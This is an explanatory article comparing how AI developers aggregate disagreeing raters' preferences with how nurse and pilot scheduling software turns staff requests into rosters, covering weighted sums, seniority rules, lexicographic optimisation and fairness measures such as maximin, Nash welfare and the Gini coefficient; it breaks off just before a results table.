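# How AI systems can combine many people's preferences, with lessons from fair shift scheduling

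## What problem do a shift roster and a shared AI model have in common?

Preference aggregation means making one decision from what several people want. Voting is a familiar example. Hospitals do it every few weeks, when a planner draws up a roster (the assignment of named workers to shifts over a planning period), and AI companies do it when they train one language model on the judgments of many people. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study the general methods in a field called social choice theory.

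Suppose two nurses, Ana and Ruth, want the same Saturday off, and the ward can spare only one of them. Ana has a friend's wedding, and Ruth has had almost no weekends off lately. In *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) presented 51 healthcare workers, nearly all in Germany, with conflicts like this one, using these reasons among others. In the planning they describe, legal and economic limits first narrow the possible rosters to a workable set, and a human planner then picks one that seems fair enough. Some workable rosters give Ana the Saturday and others give it to Ruth, so the limits don't determine who gets it.

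Suppose a user asks a language model whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer works through a list of factors in 356 words. Another replies in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters, the people whose comparisons of a model's answers help to train it, disagree about which answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the source of this example, examined the individual judgments behind two large datasets. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody felt strongly, it found raters on opposite sides in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

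These disagreements arose mostly because raters wanted different things, so adding more raters would not average them out as it would slips of attention. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length played a part in 38% of the cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second, while mistakes in an answer played a part in 14% and 24%. The three researchers who did the sorting agreed with one another only moderately, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters truly disagree, learning a single score for each answer is no longer just estimation. Whoever trains the model is aggregating preferences, whether or not they think of it that way.

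### The basic terms

A preference is a comparison, such as Ana preferring a roster that gives her Saturday off to one that doesn't. A stakeholder is anyone the decision affects. Ana and Ruth are stakeholders, and so are the colleagues on duty that day and the patients, though the patients have no vote on the roster. It is much less obvious who the stakeholders are for a language model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper, leaves open who they are, which of them give feedback, and how much each person's feedback counts. Raters are a small group and users are a far larger one, but a model's answers also affect many people who have never used it.

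A hard constraint is a rule that every acceptable roster must satisfy. A soft constraint is a wish that the scheduling software may override, but it counts a penalty for doing so. In *A Hybrid Model of Integer Programming and Variable Neighbourhood Search*, Burke, Li and Qu worked on five-week rosters for 16 nurses in Dutch intensive care. Their hard constraints included two free days after a run of night shifts, and their soft constraints included complete weekends, in which a nurse works both days or neither. In the example, the staffing minimum that keeps either Ana or Ruth at work is a hard constraint, and each woman's wish for the day off is a soft one.

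Someone has to decide which constraints are hard, and the choices can be odd. One of the ten hard constraints on the Dutch list is "No late shifts for one particular nurse", which looks a lot like a personal circumstance that someone decided to make non-negotiable.

An aggregation rule takes everyone's preferences and returns a decision. Examples include letting the longest-serving nurse decide and holding a vote of the whole ward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* applies the term to any mapping from preferences to outcomes, however people carry it out. A planner who goes by feel is therefore also applying a rule, provided she would decide the same case the same way twice. If two voters each choose between two options, there are four possible combinations of votes. Each combination can lead to three results (either option or a tie), so there are 3 × 3 × 3 ×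 3 = 81 different rules. Most are unreasonable, such as one that always picks the option both voters rejected, but more than one reasonable rule remains.

Pareto efficiency rules out some rosters. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Say Ana has Tuesday off and Ruth has Thursday off, each would rather have the other's day, and nobody else minds. That roster is inefficient because a swap would make both better off. If both also want Saturday off and the ward can spare one of them, making both work is inefficient too. But giving the day off to either one is efficient, so the test doesn't settle who should get it. The test is attractive because it depends only on whether each person is better or worse off in her own judgment, so nobody has to decide whether Ana's gain is bigger than Ruth's loss.

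### Rankings and scores

Ana can report which days she would like off in two ways. She can rank Saturday first, Sunday second and Friday third. Or she can give each day a preference score, a number for how much she wants it off, such as 9 for Saturday, 4 for Sunday and 3 for Friday. Unlike the ranking, the scores show that Saturday matters a great deal to her and the order of the other two hardly at all.

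AI developers collect both rankings and scores. In the first of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, raters compared two answers directly, and in the second they scored each answer from 1 to 5. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, contains both. About 1,000 people ranked four answers to a prompt and then rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid) to 10 (include). The scores reveal conflicts that a ranking alone would hide. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the positively rated criteria included both leaving out moral or religious commentary and adding the relevant Islamic context, which no answer can fully do at once.

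Rankings are easier for people to give, and they are enough for many purposes, but they can't settle the choice between Ana and Ruth. Each puts her own free Saturday first, and nothing in the two rankings breaks the tie. With more people and options, a stranger problem can arise, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three nurses vote on three shift patterns for the summer. The first ranks them early, late, mixed; the second late, mixed, early; the third mixed, early, late. Two of the three prefer early to late, two prefer late to mixed, and two prefer mixed to early. Whichever pattern the ward adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

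The economist Kenneth Arrow generalised the difficulty in 1951. He asked for a rule that:

- accepts whatever rankings people happen to have;
- always returns a consistent ranking for the group;
- follows any preference that everybody shares;
- orders two options only by how people order those two;
- lets no single person dictate the result.

With three or more options, no such rule exists. The economist Amartya Sen showed that asking people for numbers, which hold more information than rankings, does not avoid Arrow's result unless one person's numbers can be compared with another's.

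### Comparing one person's scores with another's

Suppose two nurses, Ana and Ruth, both want a Saturday off. Ana scores having it free at 9 and Ruth scores it at 6, and both score working it at 0. If the planner picks the roster with the highest total score, Ana gets the day off. But Ruth may never score anything above 6. If the planner doubles all her scores, her ranking and the proportions between her preferences stay the same, so the new numbers describe her equally well. Her score for the free Saturday is now 12, and she gets the day off instead. The decision depends on the scale of the scores, which gives the planner no information about either nurse.

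Two people who measure length in different, unknown units can work out the conversion by measuring the same table. There seems to be no such shared object for satisfaction. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that we lack any "outside thing" for both people to measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026) start from this complaint in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and report broad agreement among economists that any systematic comparison of people's satisfaction has to bring in value judgments from outside.

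In Caradonna and Raines's theory, a common unit requires some change to the outcome that raises everyone's welfare number by the same amount. Suppose each nurse's welfare were just the value of her free days plus her pay in euros. Another 50 euros would then add 50 to either nurse's total, and a planner could say that the Saturday is worth 120 euros to Ana and 90 to Ruth. Caradonna and Raines claim only that the planner has a justification for treating the differences as if they lay on one scale, not that a euro feels the same to both women. Some groups have no common unit. Others have several, which can rank the same outcomes differently, and then somebody must choose the unit on other grounds. That choice is still a value judgment, although it is easier to see.

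A cruder remedy is to stretch each person's scores so that their best option counts as 10 and their worst as 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection that it is not obviously fair to treat someone content with cheap food as no better off than someone whom only caviar satisfies. On the ward, stretching would give a nurse who barely minds which shift she works the same influence over the roster as one who loses her childcare if she gets the wrong shift.

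Builders of AI datasets mostly assume that different people's ratings are comparable. Zhang and colleagues treat a gap of one point on the 1-to-5 scale as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one, whether the rater is strict or generous. Hitzig and colleagues average the −10 to 10 ratings across participants before combining them into a score, and say their method may not be the best. Both are reasonable working choices, but they also affect whose preferences count as strong.

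### Separate shares and one shared outcome

The two cases also differ in a way that most of the later comparisons depend on. Ana and Ruth agree that a free Saturday is a good thing, but there is only one to give. The raters of the necklace answers face no shortage, since a short answer for one user takes nothing from another who likes long ones. Their preferences conflict only because the company wants one way of answering for everybody.

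In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) distinguish private goods from public decisions. When people divide private goods, each person gets a bundle and cares only about what is in it. A roster comes close to this, because Ana has her free days and Ruth has hers. In a public decision, everyone lives with the same result. Their example is a couple choosing a restaurant, where Alice loves Italian food and dislikes Indian, while Bob loves Indian and dislikes Italian. If they are choosing only one dinner, some trade-off is unavoidable, and it may be impossible to make both of them happy. Choosing a single default for a language model, meaning the way it behaves when the user has asked for nothing special, is the same kind of decision, but it affects many more people.

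This difference matters because some ideas of fairness do not carry over from one setting to the other. Ruth can envy Ana's roster, and much of the theory of fair division is about limiting such envy. Alice cannot sensibly envy Bob, because if they changed places she would still be eating the same food. Other ideas carry over in weaker form. Mathematically, private goods are a special case of public decisions (each free Saturday can be treated as a decision whose options are the people who might get it), so a guarantee proved for public decisions also holds for private goods. The reverse does not follow, and one of the rules that Conitzer and colleagues study has clearly stronger guarantees when the goods are private.

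The ward makes some shared decisions too. The Dutch hospital and its software designers agreed on an order of priority for the soft constraints, and it applied to all 16 nurses. An AI company, for its part, doesn't have to give everyone the same model. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated users' tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers, and then simulated different ways of matching users with ten models. When each user had to stay with one model, 53% got a different model from the one that suits the average user best.

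The gain from this matching alone is small, which weakens the case against a shared default. Users would prefer their personal model's answer to the default's about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no gain. Choosing an answer by the prompt alone gives 54%, and choosing by both the prompt and the user's tastes gives 65%. These are predictions from votes cast in 2024 and 2025 on models that newer ones have since overtaken, and Fradkin and colleagues put more weight on the method than on the exact figures.

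Separate shares also cannot settle everything. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value reached a quarter. Some people asked for safety guardrails, while others wanted them removed. A preference for short answers affects only the user who has it, but a setting that lets a model help with political manipulation also affects the people being manipulated, who never chose it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company's first report on the survey that also produced CoVal, acknowledges that on some matters "no single default will satisfy everyone" and suggests there could be several. Even then, the company would have to make a public decision about the limits that apply to all of them.

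### Why scheduling is a useful case

Researchers had been working on employee scheduling for more than 40 years when Burke and colleagues wrote about the Dutch ward, so there is a long record of what people have tried. Many of the rules a roster must follow are written down, in that ward's case in national law and a collective labour agreement. The planner also knows the staff and can ask Ruth why she wants the Saturday. Standard methods for training AI models, by contrast, treat raters as interchangeable, as Halpern and colleagues note, and then apply the raters' answers to users nobody has asked. A ward also makes a new roster every few weeks with largely the same staff, so someone who doesn't get one Saturday may get the next.

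Fairness may also matter for measurable outcomes such as job satisfaction. Uhde and colleagues cite research that links job satisfaction to how fairly workers think their organisation treats them, and a healthcare study that links good scheduling to a sense of fair treatment. Both findings are correlations, and the evidence on such outcomes is thinner than four decades of work on scheduling would suggest. Uhde and colleagues complain that most of this work has focused on the technical problem of computing rosters and treated the views of the people who work them as secondary.

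## How does scheduling software turn individual requests into a roster?

A standard way to compute a roster is to write it as an integer program, a set of equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. For every nurse n, day d and shift s there is one unknown, x(n, d, s), which equals 1 if the nurse works that shift and 0 if she doesn't. A simple version for a ward with early, late and night shifts looks like this:

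- **Coverage:** for each day and shift, the x values of all the nurses add up to at least the number of staff the ward needs.
- **One shift a day:** x(n, d, early) + x(n, d, late) + x(n, d, night) ≤ 1 for each nurse and day.
- **Rest:** x(n, d, night) + x(n, d + 1, early) ≤ 1, so nobody goes straight from a night shift into an early one.
- **Objective:** make the sum of w(n) × p(n, d, s) × x(n, d, s), over all nurses, days and shifts, as large as possible.

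Here p is the preference score the nurse gives the shift, and w(n) is a weight on her scores, which may be 1 for everyone. Multiplying by x means a score counts only if she works the shift. A request for a free Saturday can be entered as a negative score for every shift that day.

Scheduling 16 nurses over 35 days with three shifts a day involves 1,680 yes-or-no unknowns, and the number of ways to fill them in has 506 digits. A solver (general-purpose software for such problems) can avoid checking them all. It first allows fractions, such as assigning half of Ana to Saturday. The score of the best fractional answer is a ceiling that no real roster can beat. The solver then splits the problem in two, with Ana working on Saturday in one branch and off in the other, and works out a new ceiling for each. If a branch's ceiling is no higher than the score of a roster the solver has already found,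 it drops that branch. This method, called branch and bound, can prove that a roster is the best one by the objective somebody wrote down, without examining most of the others.

### What a weight decides

Requests for shifts and days off are only some of the soft constraints on a real ward. The usual objective is therefore a sum of penalties, w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ and so on, where each v measures how badly the roster breaks one soft constraint and each w is that constraint's weight. The solver searches for the roster with the smallest total.

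Suppose the software adds 10 penalty points for refusing a requested Saturday off and 3 for each isolated working day, meaning one with a day off on either side. It will give Ana her Saturday off if that causes three isolated days among her colleagues (9 points), but not if it causes four (12 points). The two weights determine how many isolated days the software will accept to grant one person's Saturday request.

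People usually set these weights by hand. Kletzander and Musliu (2023) explain in *Dynamic Weight Setting for Personnel Scheduling with Many Objectives* that this is hard because the same change to a weight can have different effects depending on what else is in the sum. Someone, typically a planner or whoever configures the software, has to run the program, look at the roster, adjust the weights and run it again.

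In Kletzander and Musliu's system, the user specifies results instead of weights, such as cutting one kind of penalty by 10% without raising another by more than 5%. If a roster misses one of these thresholds, the software multiplies the corresponding weight by 2 to 10 and solves the problem again. It stops after several rounds without progress and rates each constraint from 0 to 3 for how much it seems to hinder progress. They tested the system on schedules for Austrian bus drivers. This method spares the planner a lot of guessing, but the final weights come from a search, so it would be odd to defend them as anyone's judgment of what a free Saturday is worth.

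A weighted sum can never select some good rosters, whatever the weights. Suppose only three rosters are possible. One is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ruth, another is worth 0 to Ana and 10 to Ruth, and the third is worth 4 to each. The third is Pareto efficient, since switching to either of the others would hurt one of them. With equal weights, it scores 8 and the others score 10. With unequal weights, the winner is the roster worth 10 to the person with the larger weight. In *Achieving compromise solutions in nurse rostering by using automatically estimated acceptance thresholds*, Böðvarsdóttir, Smet and colleagues (2020) cite this tendency towards imbalance as a standard criticism of weighted sums, along with the assumption that any goal can be traded against any other.

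A weighted sum is also hard to explain to the person who loses. Ruth's request may have lost to a dozen small gains across the ward, based on weights she has probably never seen. Some wishes never get into the sum. The Dutch software company ORTEC noticed that planners at hospitals using its product often build rosters by hand instead of using the optimiser. Tjhay suggests in a student thesis that some soft constraints may be unstated or hard to put into a formula.

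### The Toronto tool: fill the shifts first

*Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* (2021) describes a spreadsheet tool that Anderson, Bodur and colleagues built for the City of Toronto, which runs ten long-term care homes. The tool doesn't need a numerical rate for weighing staffing against preferences. It schedules only part-time nursing staff, because full-timers have a fixed rotation that repeats every six weeks. Part-timers are often short of hours, so they may want to gain shifts as well as avoid them.

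The tool works in this order:

1. Each part-timer scores every shift in the next six weeks from 0 to 3, where 0 means unavailable and 3 means most wanted.
2. The tool subtracts the full-timers' shifts from the staffing each unit needs, which leaves the shifts open to part-timers.
3. A first integer program finds the largest number of open shifts that the part-timers can fill within the rules.
4. A second program keeps that number as a hard constraint and, among the rosters that reach it, picks one with the highest total preference score.

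If the first program can fill 80 shifts, the second excludes any roster that fills 79, even if every nurse would prefer it. As a result, only 54% of the assigned shifts in one pool of five nurses were first choices, compared with more than 90% in the other pools. Anderson and colleagues put staffing first because managers have to cover each gap with overtime, phone calls or nurses from other units, who don't know the residents.

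The hard constraints include at most ten shifts in two weeks, at most ten weekend shifts in six weeks, and at least 11 hours between shifts. All shifts last eight hours, so skipping one gives a nurse only eight hours of rest, while skipping two gives 16. The 11-hour rule therefore guarantees 16 hours in practice. The rule can be written as one inequality: a nurse works at most one of any three consecutive shifts. This also prevents anyone from working twice in a day.

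The city's seniority rules, known as the Armstrong rules, were much harder to write down. They divide each pool of part-timers into four tiers by length of service, and each tier has a minimum number of shifts per two-week block. In one example with nine nurses, the minimums were 8 shifts for the top three, 6 for the next two, 4 for the two after that and 3 for the last two. The rules then work as follows:

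- While a nurse is below her minimum, nobody junior to her gets any shifts.
- Nobody goes above her minimum until everyone junior to her has reached theirs.
- After that, extra shifts go out one at a time in order of seniority. Counting from each nurse's own minimum, a senior nurse is never behind a junior one and never more than one shift ahead.

The rules allow an exception when a nurse's availability or a hard constraint stops her from working more. Without it, if the most senior nurse had a minimum of eight shifts but was available for only seven, the first rule would leave everyone below her with nothing. In the nine-nurse example, the most senior nurse got 4 shifts in one block instead of 8 because she had reached the weekend limit, and everybody else still got at least their minimum.

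Seniority thus largely determines how many shifts a nurse works, and the scores help determine which ones. Suppose Ana and Ruth will each work one of two shifts. Ana scores both at 3, while Ruth scores Monday at 3 and Tuesday at 1. The total is 6 if Ruth works Monday and 4 if Ana does, so Ruth gets Monday. Ana's high scores didn't help her because they were the same for both shifts. When the tool was first introduced, most scores were 3s, perhaps because nurses feared that a low score would lead to fewer shifts.

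Writing the rules as inequalities also revealed that managers disagreed about when to make exceptions to the city's seniority rules, though they knew why the rules existed. Practice varied between homes and sometimes within a single home. Clerks working by hand could each follow their own version for years, but a program needs a single definition, so Anderson and colleagues interviewed managers, nurses and scheduling clerks to arrive at one.

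The tool sometimes misses the true maximum. The project's free solver was too slow with the exact seniority rules, so the working version first gives each nurse no more than her minimum. A simpler procedure then offers the remaining shifts to the most senior nurse available and moves shifts between nurses where the rules allow. This usually came close to the exact answer, but in one badly understaffed pool it left 16 of 162 shifts empty, while the exact program left 12.

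For each shift that a nurse was available for but didn't get, the output shows one or more codes:

| Code | Reason |
|---|---|
| B | Too close to another of her shifts |
| M | She already has ten shifts in the two-week block |
| W | She already has ten weekend shifts in the six weeks |
| D | Other nurses have filled the demand under the seniority rules |

The codes give a better explanation than a weighted sum can, although managers use them mainly to check the roster. The D code is the least informative because it covers losing a shift to either a more senior or a less senior colleague, and the tool also prints it where there was no part-time shift to fill.

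### The Air Canada system: one pilot at a time

Unlike the Toronto tool, which ranks two goals, airlines that use a preferential bidding system rank people. Crew members bid by giving points to what they would like in their month, and the software uses the bids to build each of them a personal schedule. *The Preferential Bidding System at Air Canada* (Gamache, Soumis and colleagues, 1998) describes a system the airline had used since May 1995. It builds schedules mainly from pairings, which are sequences of flights that start and end at the same base. A schedule's score is the sum of the points its owner gave to the items in it.

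*Branch and Cut at the Subproblem Level in a Column Generation Approach* (Achour, Gamache and Soumis, 2003) describes a procedure that schedules pilots in order of seniority. The software starts with the most senior pilot and finds her highest-scoring schedule that still lets the other pilots cover all the remaining pairings with legal schedules. It fixes her schedule, removes her pairings from the list and moves on to the next pilot. When it reaches the twentieth pilot, it maximizes only that pilot's score. More junior pilots appear only in the constraints, which guarantee each of them a legal schedule for the month but don't take their preferences into account.

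In what economists call a serial dictatorship, people choose in a fixed order, and each takes everything they want from what is left. Air Canada's version is slightly milder, because a senior pilot can't take a monthly schedule that would leave some flights without a crew. Otherwise, one point for a senior pilot outweighs any number of points for a junior one. If the senior pilot would score 60 and the junior pilot 10 in one roster, and 59 and 90 in another, the software picks the first. Mathematicians call this lexicographic order, because a dictionary also orders words by their first letters before their second.

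In principle, weights could produce the same result. If every score is a whole number from 0 to 99, each pilot's weight must be 100 times that of the next pilot down in seniority, so that no gain for junior pilots can outweigh a single point for a more senior one. With 150 pilots, the most senior pilot's weight is a 1 followed by 298 zeros. Computers normally keep about 16 significant digits, so the junior pilots' wishes would be lost to rounding. Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier (2022), in *Linear Lexicographic Optimization and Preferential Bidding System*, report that earlier researchers gave up on weights for this reason and served the pilots one by one.

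Some airlines don't build schedules in seniority order. Achour and colleagues found that preferential bidding, which follows seniority, was used mostly in North America. They list Lufthansa, Alitalia and Swissair among the airlines whose software was designed to maximize total satisfaction across all employees. A junior pilot who submitted the same bids under both systems could get very different monthly schedules.

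### How column generation makes this computable

In the airline programs, each unknown stands for a possible month's schedule for a particular pilot, and equals 1 if the pilot gets it. Every schedule in the main program is already legal. In the problem that Tellache and colleagues studied, a legal 30-day month had at most 17 working days, at least seven days off in a row and no more than 85 flight hours, among other limits. This makes the main program simpler, since it only has to give each pilot one schedule and cover every pairing, but there can be millions of legal schedules.

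Column generation avoids this problem by writing down only the schedules that might help, each as a column in the program's table of numbers. It starts with a short list of schedules and finds the best combination of them, allowing fractions. The solution also gives each pairing a value, which is roughly how much the current pilot's best score would rise if the pairing had room for one more person.

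The program next searches for a missing schedule whose points exceed the total price of its pairings. Suppose the price is 6 for a Paris trip and 1 for a Rome trip, and the current pilot gave them 8 and 5 points. Subtracting the prices leaves 2 points for Paris and 4 for Rome, so the search leans towards Rome. It treats the month as a map on which every permitted route is a legal schedule, and looks for the route with the most points left after prices. The program adds any useful schedule it finds to the list and recalculates the prices. When no missing schedule has more points than its total price, no schedule left off the list could improve the fractional answer, so the program doesn't need to write the rest down.

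Junior pilots' points don't count at this stage, so the program searches for their schedules using only the prices. A pairing that is hard to staff can have a price below zero, which makes the program favor schedules that include it. In effect, the program looks for junior pilots who can take the unwanted trips so that the current pilot doesn't have to.

Branch and bound then removes the fractions. To save time, the Air Canada method requires a whole schedule only for the pilot it is currently scheduling, and allows fractions of several schedules for each junior pilot. Sometimes the junior pilots later can't cover the remaining work, and the program has to go back and redo a more senior pilot's month.

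Ties cause a less visible problem. Suppose a senior pilot has two possible months that both score 40, and only one of them uses the Lisbon trip that a junior colleague wants. The original method fixed one of the two, so the junior pilot could lose Lisbon with no benefit to the senior pilot. *An Exact Solution Approach for the Preferential Bidding System Problem* (2007) solved this by listing all the schedules that reach a pilot's top score. As Tellache and colleagues explain, the software then delays the choice until the other pilots' schedules leave only one. The hardest test case, in a set with at most 91 pilots, took more than five days. Tellache and colleagues' method handles all the pilots together, comparing their scores in dictionary order throughout, and solved most of its realistic Air France problems with up to 100 pilots in about an hour.

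Shortcuts in the search can also leave pilots with worse schedules. The earlier Air Canada software discarded some partly built schedules to save time. Achour and colleagues found a way to keep them, and when they tried it on six of the airline's hardest problems, the pilots' scores improved in five. Before that, some pilots had been getting worse months than their seniority entitled them to, and they couldn't have known this from the finished schedules. Even when the software works perfectly, a junior pilot can see that a senior colleague has the Lisbon trip, but not whether that colleague badly wanted it or gave it a single point.

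### Good enough, or a choice of rosters

Strict ordering can be wasteful, because the software will make a tiny improvement on a high-priority goal no matter how much it harms the goals below. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues soften it with acceptance thresholds, levels at which a goal counts as good enough. They worked with two wards in Danish hospitals, which had 13 goals in order of priority. The software takes the goals in turn and brings each within its threshold, or as close as it can. It then makes the level it has reached a hard constraint and goes on to the next goal. It doesn't try to do better than the threshold, which leaves more room for the goals further down.

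Most of the thresholds come from the nurses' own requests. For instance, a ward may have a general rule against isolated working days, but a nurse may ask for one. Breaking the rule then does her no harm, so the software can switch it off for her on those days. When a roster misses a threshold, the planner can clearly explain that meeting it would have meant giving up something with a higher priority. A nurse will find it harder to see why her threshold was set where it was, because the software makes many of the trade-offs while estimating the thresholds, before anyone has a roster to dispute. Thresholds that are too tight also rule out rosters that everyone would have accepted.

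Multi-objective methods let a planner see the options before choosing a trade-off. They look for a set of Pareto efficient rosters, meaning rosters that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. If each woman's score were a goal in the earlier example with Ana and Ruth, the planner would see the even roster alongside the two lopsided ones. Mugdan, Frohner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Objective Optimization for Rotating Workforce Scheduling* that real scheduling problems need such methods because solving them means taking stakeholders' preferences into account.

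Some methods give planners a set of rosters to choose from, but the set may be too large to compare. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues describe one method that produced up to 2,000 rosters and another that filtered its results down to just under 100. They doubt that a planner can sensibly compare even 100, and note that neither project worked out how to present them. Kletzander and Musliu add that most of these methods were not designed for the large number of goals in real scheduling problems.

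The nurses normally see only the posted roster. One of the rejected rosters may have given Ruth her Saturday by giving somebody else a single isolated shift, and she would have no way of knowing. The planner may also choose differently next month, since the software has no rule for choosing among the rosters.

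## What makes a single roster fair?

Before a ward can choose among workable rosters by rule, it has to decide what makes one roster fairer than another. Economists and philosophers have proposed several tests, which can give different answers even in small cases. Suppose a third nurse, Joan, joins Ana and Ruth, and only four rosters satisfy the hard constraints. Each nurse scores each roster by how well her own shifts suit her. Assume for now that a point is worth the same to all three.

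| Roster | Ana | Ruth | Joan | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 180 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 5 | 245 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

### Sum, minimum and product

The utilitarian rule picks the roster with the largest sum, u₁ + u₂ + u₃, where each u is one nurse's score. It picks roster A, which has 21 points, even though Joan gets only 2 of them, because the rule depends only on the total.

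The maximin rule picks the roster with the largest minimum, min(u₁, u₂, u₃), which is roster C. The best-known argument for it comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In Chen and Hooker's summary (*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, 2020), people agree on a policy before they know who they will turn out to be. Whoever ends up worst off could reasonably reject the policy, unless she would have been even worse off under every other one. Rawls meant this for the basic institutions of a society, and Chen and Hooker think it can plausibly extend further if efficiency also counts. On its own, maximin can impose large losses on some people for a small gain to the worst off. If a fifth roster scored (20, 20, 5), maximin would still pick C, and Ana and Ruth would lose 28 points between them so that Joan could gain one.

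Maximin also depends only on the worst-off person's score. It ranks B equal to a roster scoring (9, 5, 5), because the lowest score is 5 in both. Leximin refines maximin by comparing the lowest scores first, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on. It ranks B higher because B's second-lowest score is 7. Air Canada's software makes the same dictionary-style comparison, but orders people by seniority instead of by how badly off they are. *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (2026) applies the idea to two kinds of burden: radiologists' workloads and the gaps between patients' ideal and actual scan days. For each, it makes the largest individual disadvantage as small as possible, then the second largest.

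Nash welfare is the product of the three scores, u₁ × u₂ × u₃, and it is highest for roster B. One small score makes the whole product small, so Joan's 2 gives roster A a low product. Moving from C to B raises Ana's and Ruth's scores by a sixth each and lowers Joan's by a sixth, so the product rises.

The product has another advantage when points are not worth the same to everyone. Suppose Joan doubles all her scores. Roster A now totals 23, and B and C tie at 24, so the utilitarian rule no longer picks A. Maximin switches from C to B. But every product doubles, so Nash welfare still picks B. A planner who uses it doesn't have to know whether Joan's points are worth more or less than Ana's.

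Nash welfare does depend on where each person's zero is. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining, where he multiplied together each person's gain over what she would get if the talks failed. If an old arrangement guarantees Ana and Ruth 4 points each and Joan nothing, the gains are (6, 5, 2) in roster A, (3, 3, 5) in B and (2, 2, 6) in C. The products are 60, 45 and 24, so A wins. Chen and Hooker make the general objection that a fair bargain from an unfair starting point can still end unfairly. They also argue that a rule unaffected by anyone's scale leaves out the comparisons between people that a judgment of fairness seems to need.

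All three rules belong to one family, alpha fairness, which adds up u^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α) over all the nurses, or the logarithm of u when α is 1. At α = 0 this is the plain sum, at α = 1 it ranks rosters exactly as Nash welfare does, and as α grows it approaches maximin. In the example, A scores highest when α is below about 0.56, B when α is between about 0.56 and 4.1, and C when α is higher.

Chen and Hooker complain that α has no meaning outside the formula, so it is hard to know which value suits a given case. But α does imply a rate of exchange between people, which a ward could at least debate. If Ana is at 10 and Joan is at 2, a small gain for Joan justifies a loss to Ana up to (10 ÷ 2)^α times as large, which is 5 times at α = 1 and 25 times at α = 2.

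### Measures of equality

Another approach is to make the scores as close together as possible. One measure of their spread is the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The coefficient of variation divides the square root of the variance by the mean, which gives 0.51 for roster A and 0.15 for B. The Gini coefficient, best known from income statistics, adds up the gaps between every pair of people's scores and divides by the number of people times the total score. In roster A the gaps are 1, 8 and 7, so the Gini coefficient is 16 ÷ (3 × 21), or about 0.25. In B it is 0.07.

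Every nurse is much better off in C than in D, but these measures, which only capture differences between nurses, are all zero for both rosters because neither has any such differences. Similarly, *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026), which compares fairness rules for matching kidney patients with donors, points out that a plan giving nobody any chance of a transplant has a Gini coefficient of 0.

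More fundamentally, Chen and Hooker object that these measures give no priority to people who are badly off. Evening out wealth among millionaires can improve the Gini coefficient as much as a transfer that helps the very poor.

Even so, measures of spread are common in hospital scheduling. Fuchs, Schimmelpfeng and Brunner (2025) reviewed 97 papers in *A roadmap for integrating fairness in personnel planning and scheduling in hospitals*. They found 34 that added up deviations or differences across all the staff, and 22 that looked only at the worst-off employee. This may be partly because 57 of the papers measured working time, while only 27 measured employees' satisfaction or utility. If three nurses must cover 18 night shifts between them, planners can't equalise the load by giving everyone more nights, and an even split also gives the best result for whoever works the most. Planners risk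 choosing Roster D when they apply the same measures to the quality of people's schedules, which has no fixed total.

Adding up deviations has a different flaw, which is that it ignores how evenly they are shared. Suppose three nurses each have a target of five night shifts, but the ward needs 18 in total. Rosters with (8, 5, 5) and (6, 6, 6) nights both deviate from the targets by 3 in total, although one nurse works all the extra nights in the first. Fuchs and colleagues note that some papers avoid this by squaring each deviation before adding them up. The totals are then 9 and 3, so the even roster scores better.

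The simplest way to avoid choosing roster D is to count the total as well. One formula in *Cooperative Search for Fair Nurse Rosters* (Martin, Ouelhadj and colleagues, 2013) adds the nurses' deviations from the average penalty to the sum of their penalties. For scores, where higher is better, the equivalent is to subtract the deviations from the mean from the sum. This gives 11 for A, 16.3 for B, 18 for C and 3 for D, so C wins and D comes last.

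Equal numbers of duties are a poor target when people work different hours. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2025) instead assigns duties in proportion to each physician's availability, which is the number of days she isn't absent multiplied by her employment rate. Say Ana works full time for 28 days, Ruth works half time for 28 days, and Joan works full time but takes 14 days' leave. Their availabilities are 28, 14 and 14, so they would split 12 night duties 6, 3 and 3. This formula gives Joan fewer nights because she took leave, but Ana might object that Joan should make up the nights she missed.

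### What happened when researchers changed the objective

The usual objective in nurse rostering, a weighted sum of penalties, is utilitarian, so good months for some nurses can offset a terrible month for another. In *A study on fairness objectives for nurse rostering*, Smet and Vanden Berghe proposed replacing the sum over nurses with a maximum. The software still adds up each nurse's weighted violations, but then it tries to minimize the largest individual penalty, which is the maximin rule applied to penalties.

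The two of them and three colleagues then tested the change in *Investigation of fairness measures for nurse rostering* (Smet, Martin and colleagues). Using data from four wards in two Belgian hospitals, they generated rosters for each ward twice, once with identical contracts for all the nurses and once with individual ones. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the nurses' penalties as a percentage of the average penalty.

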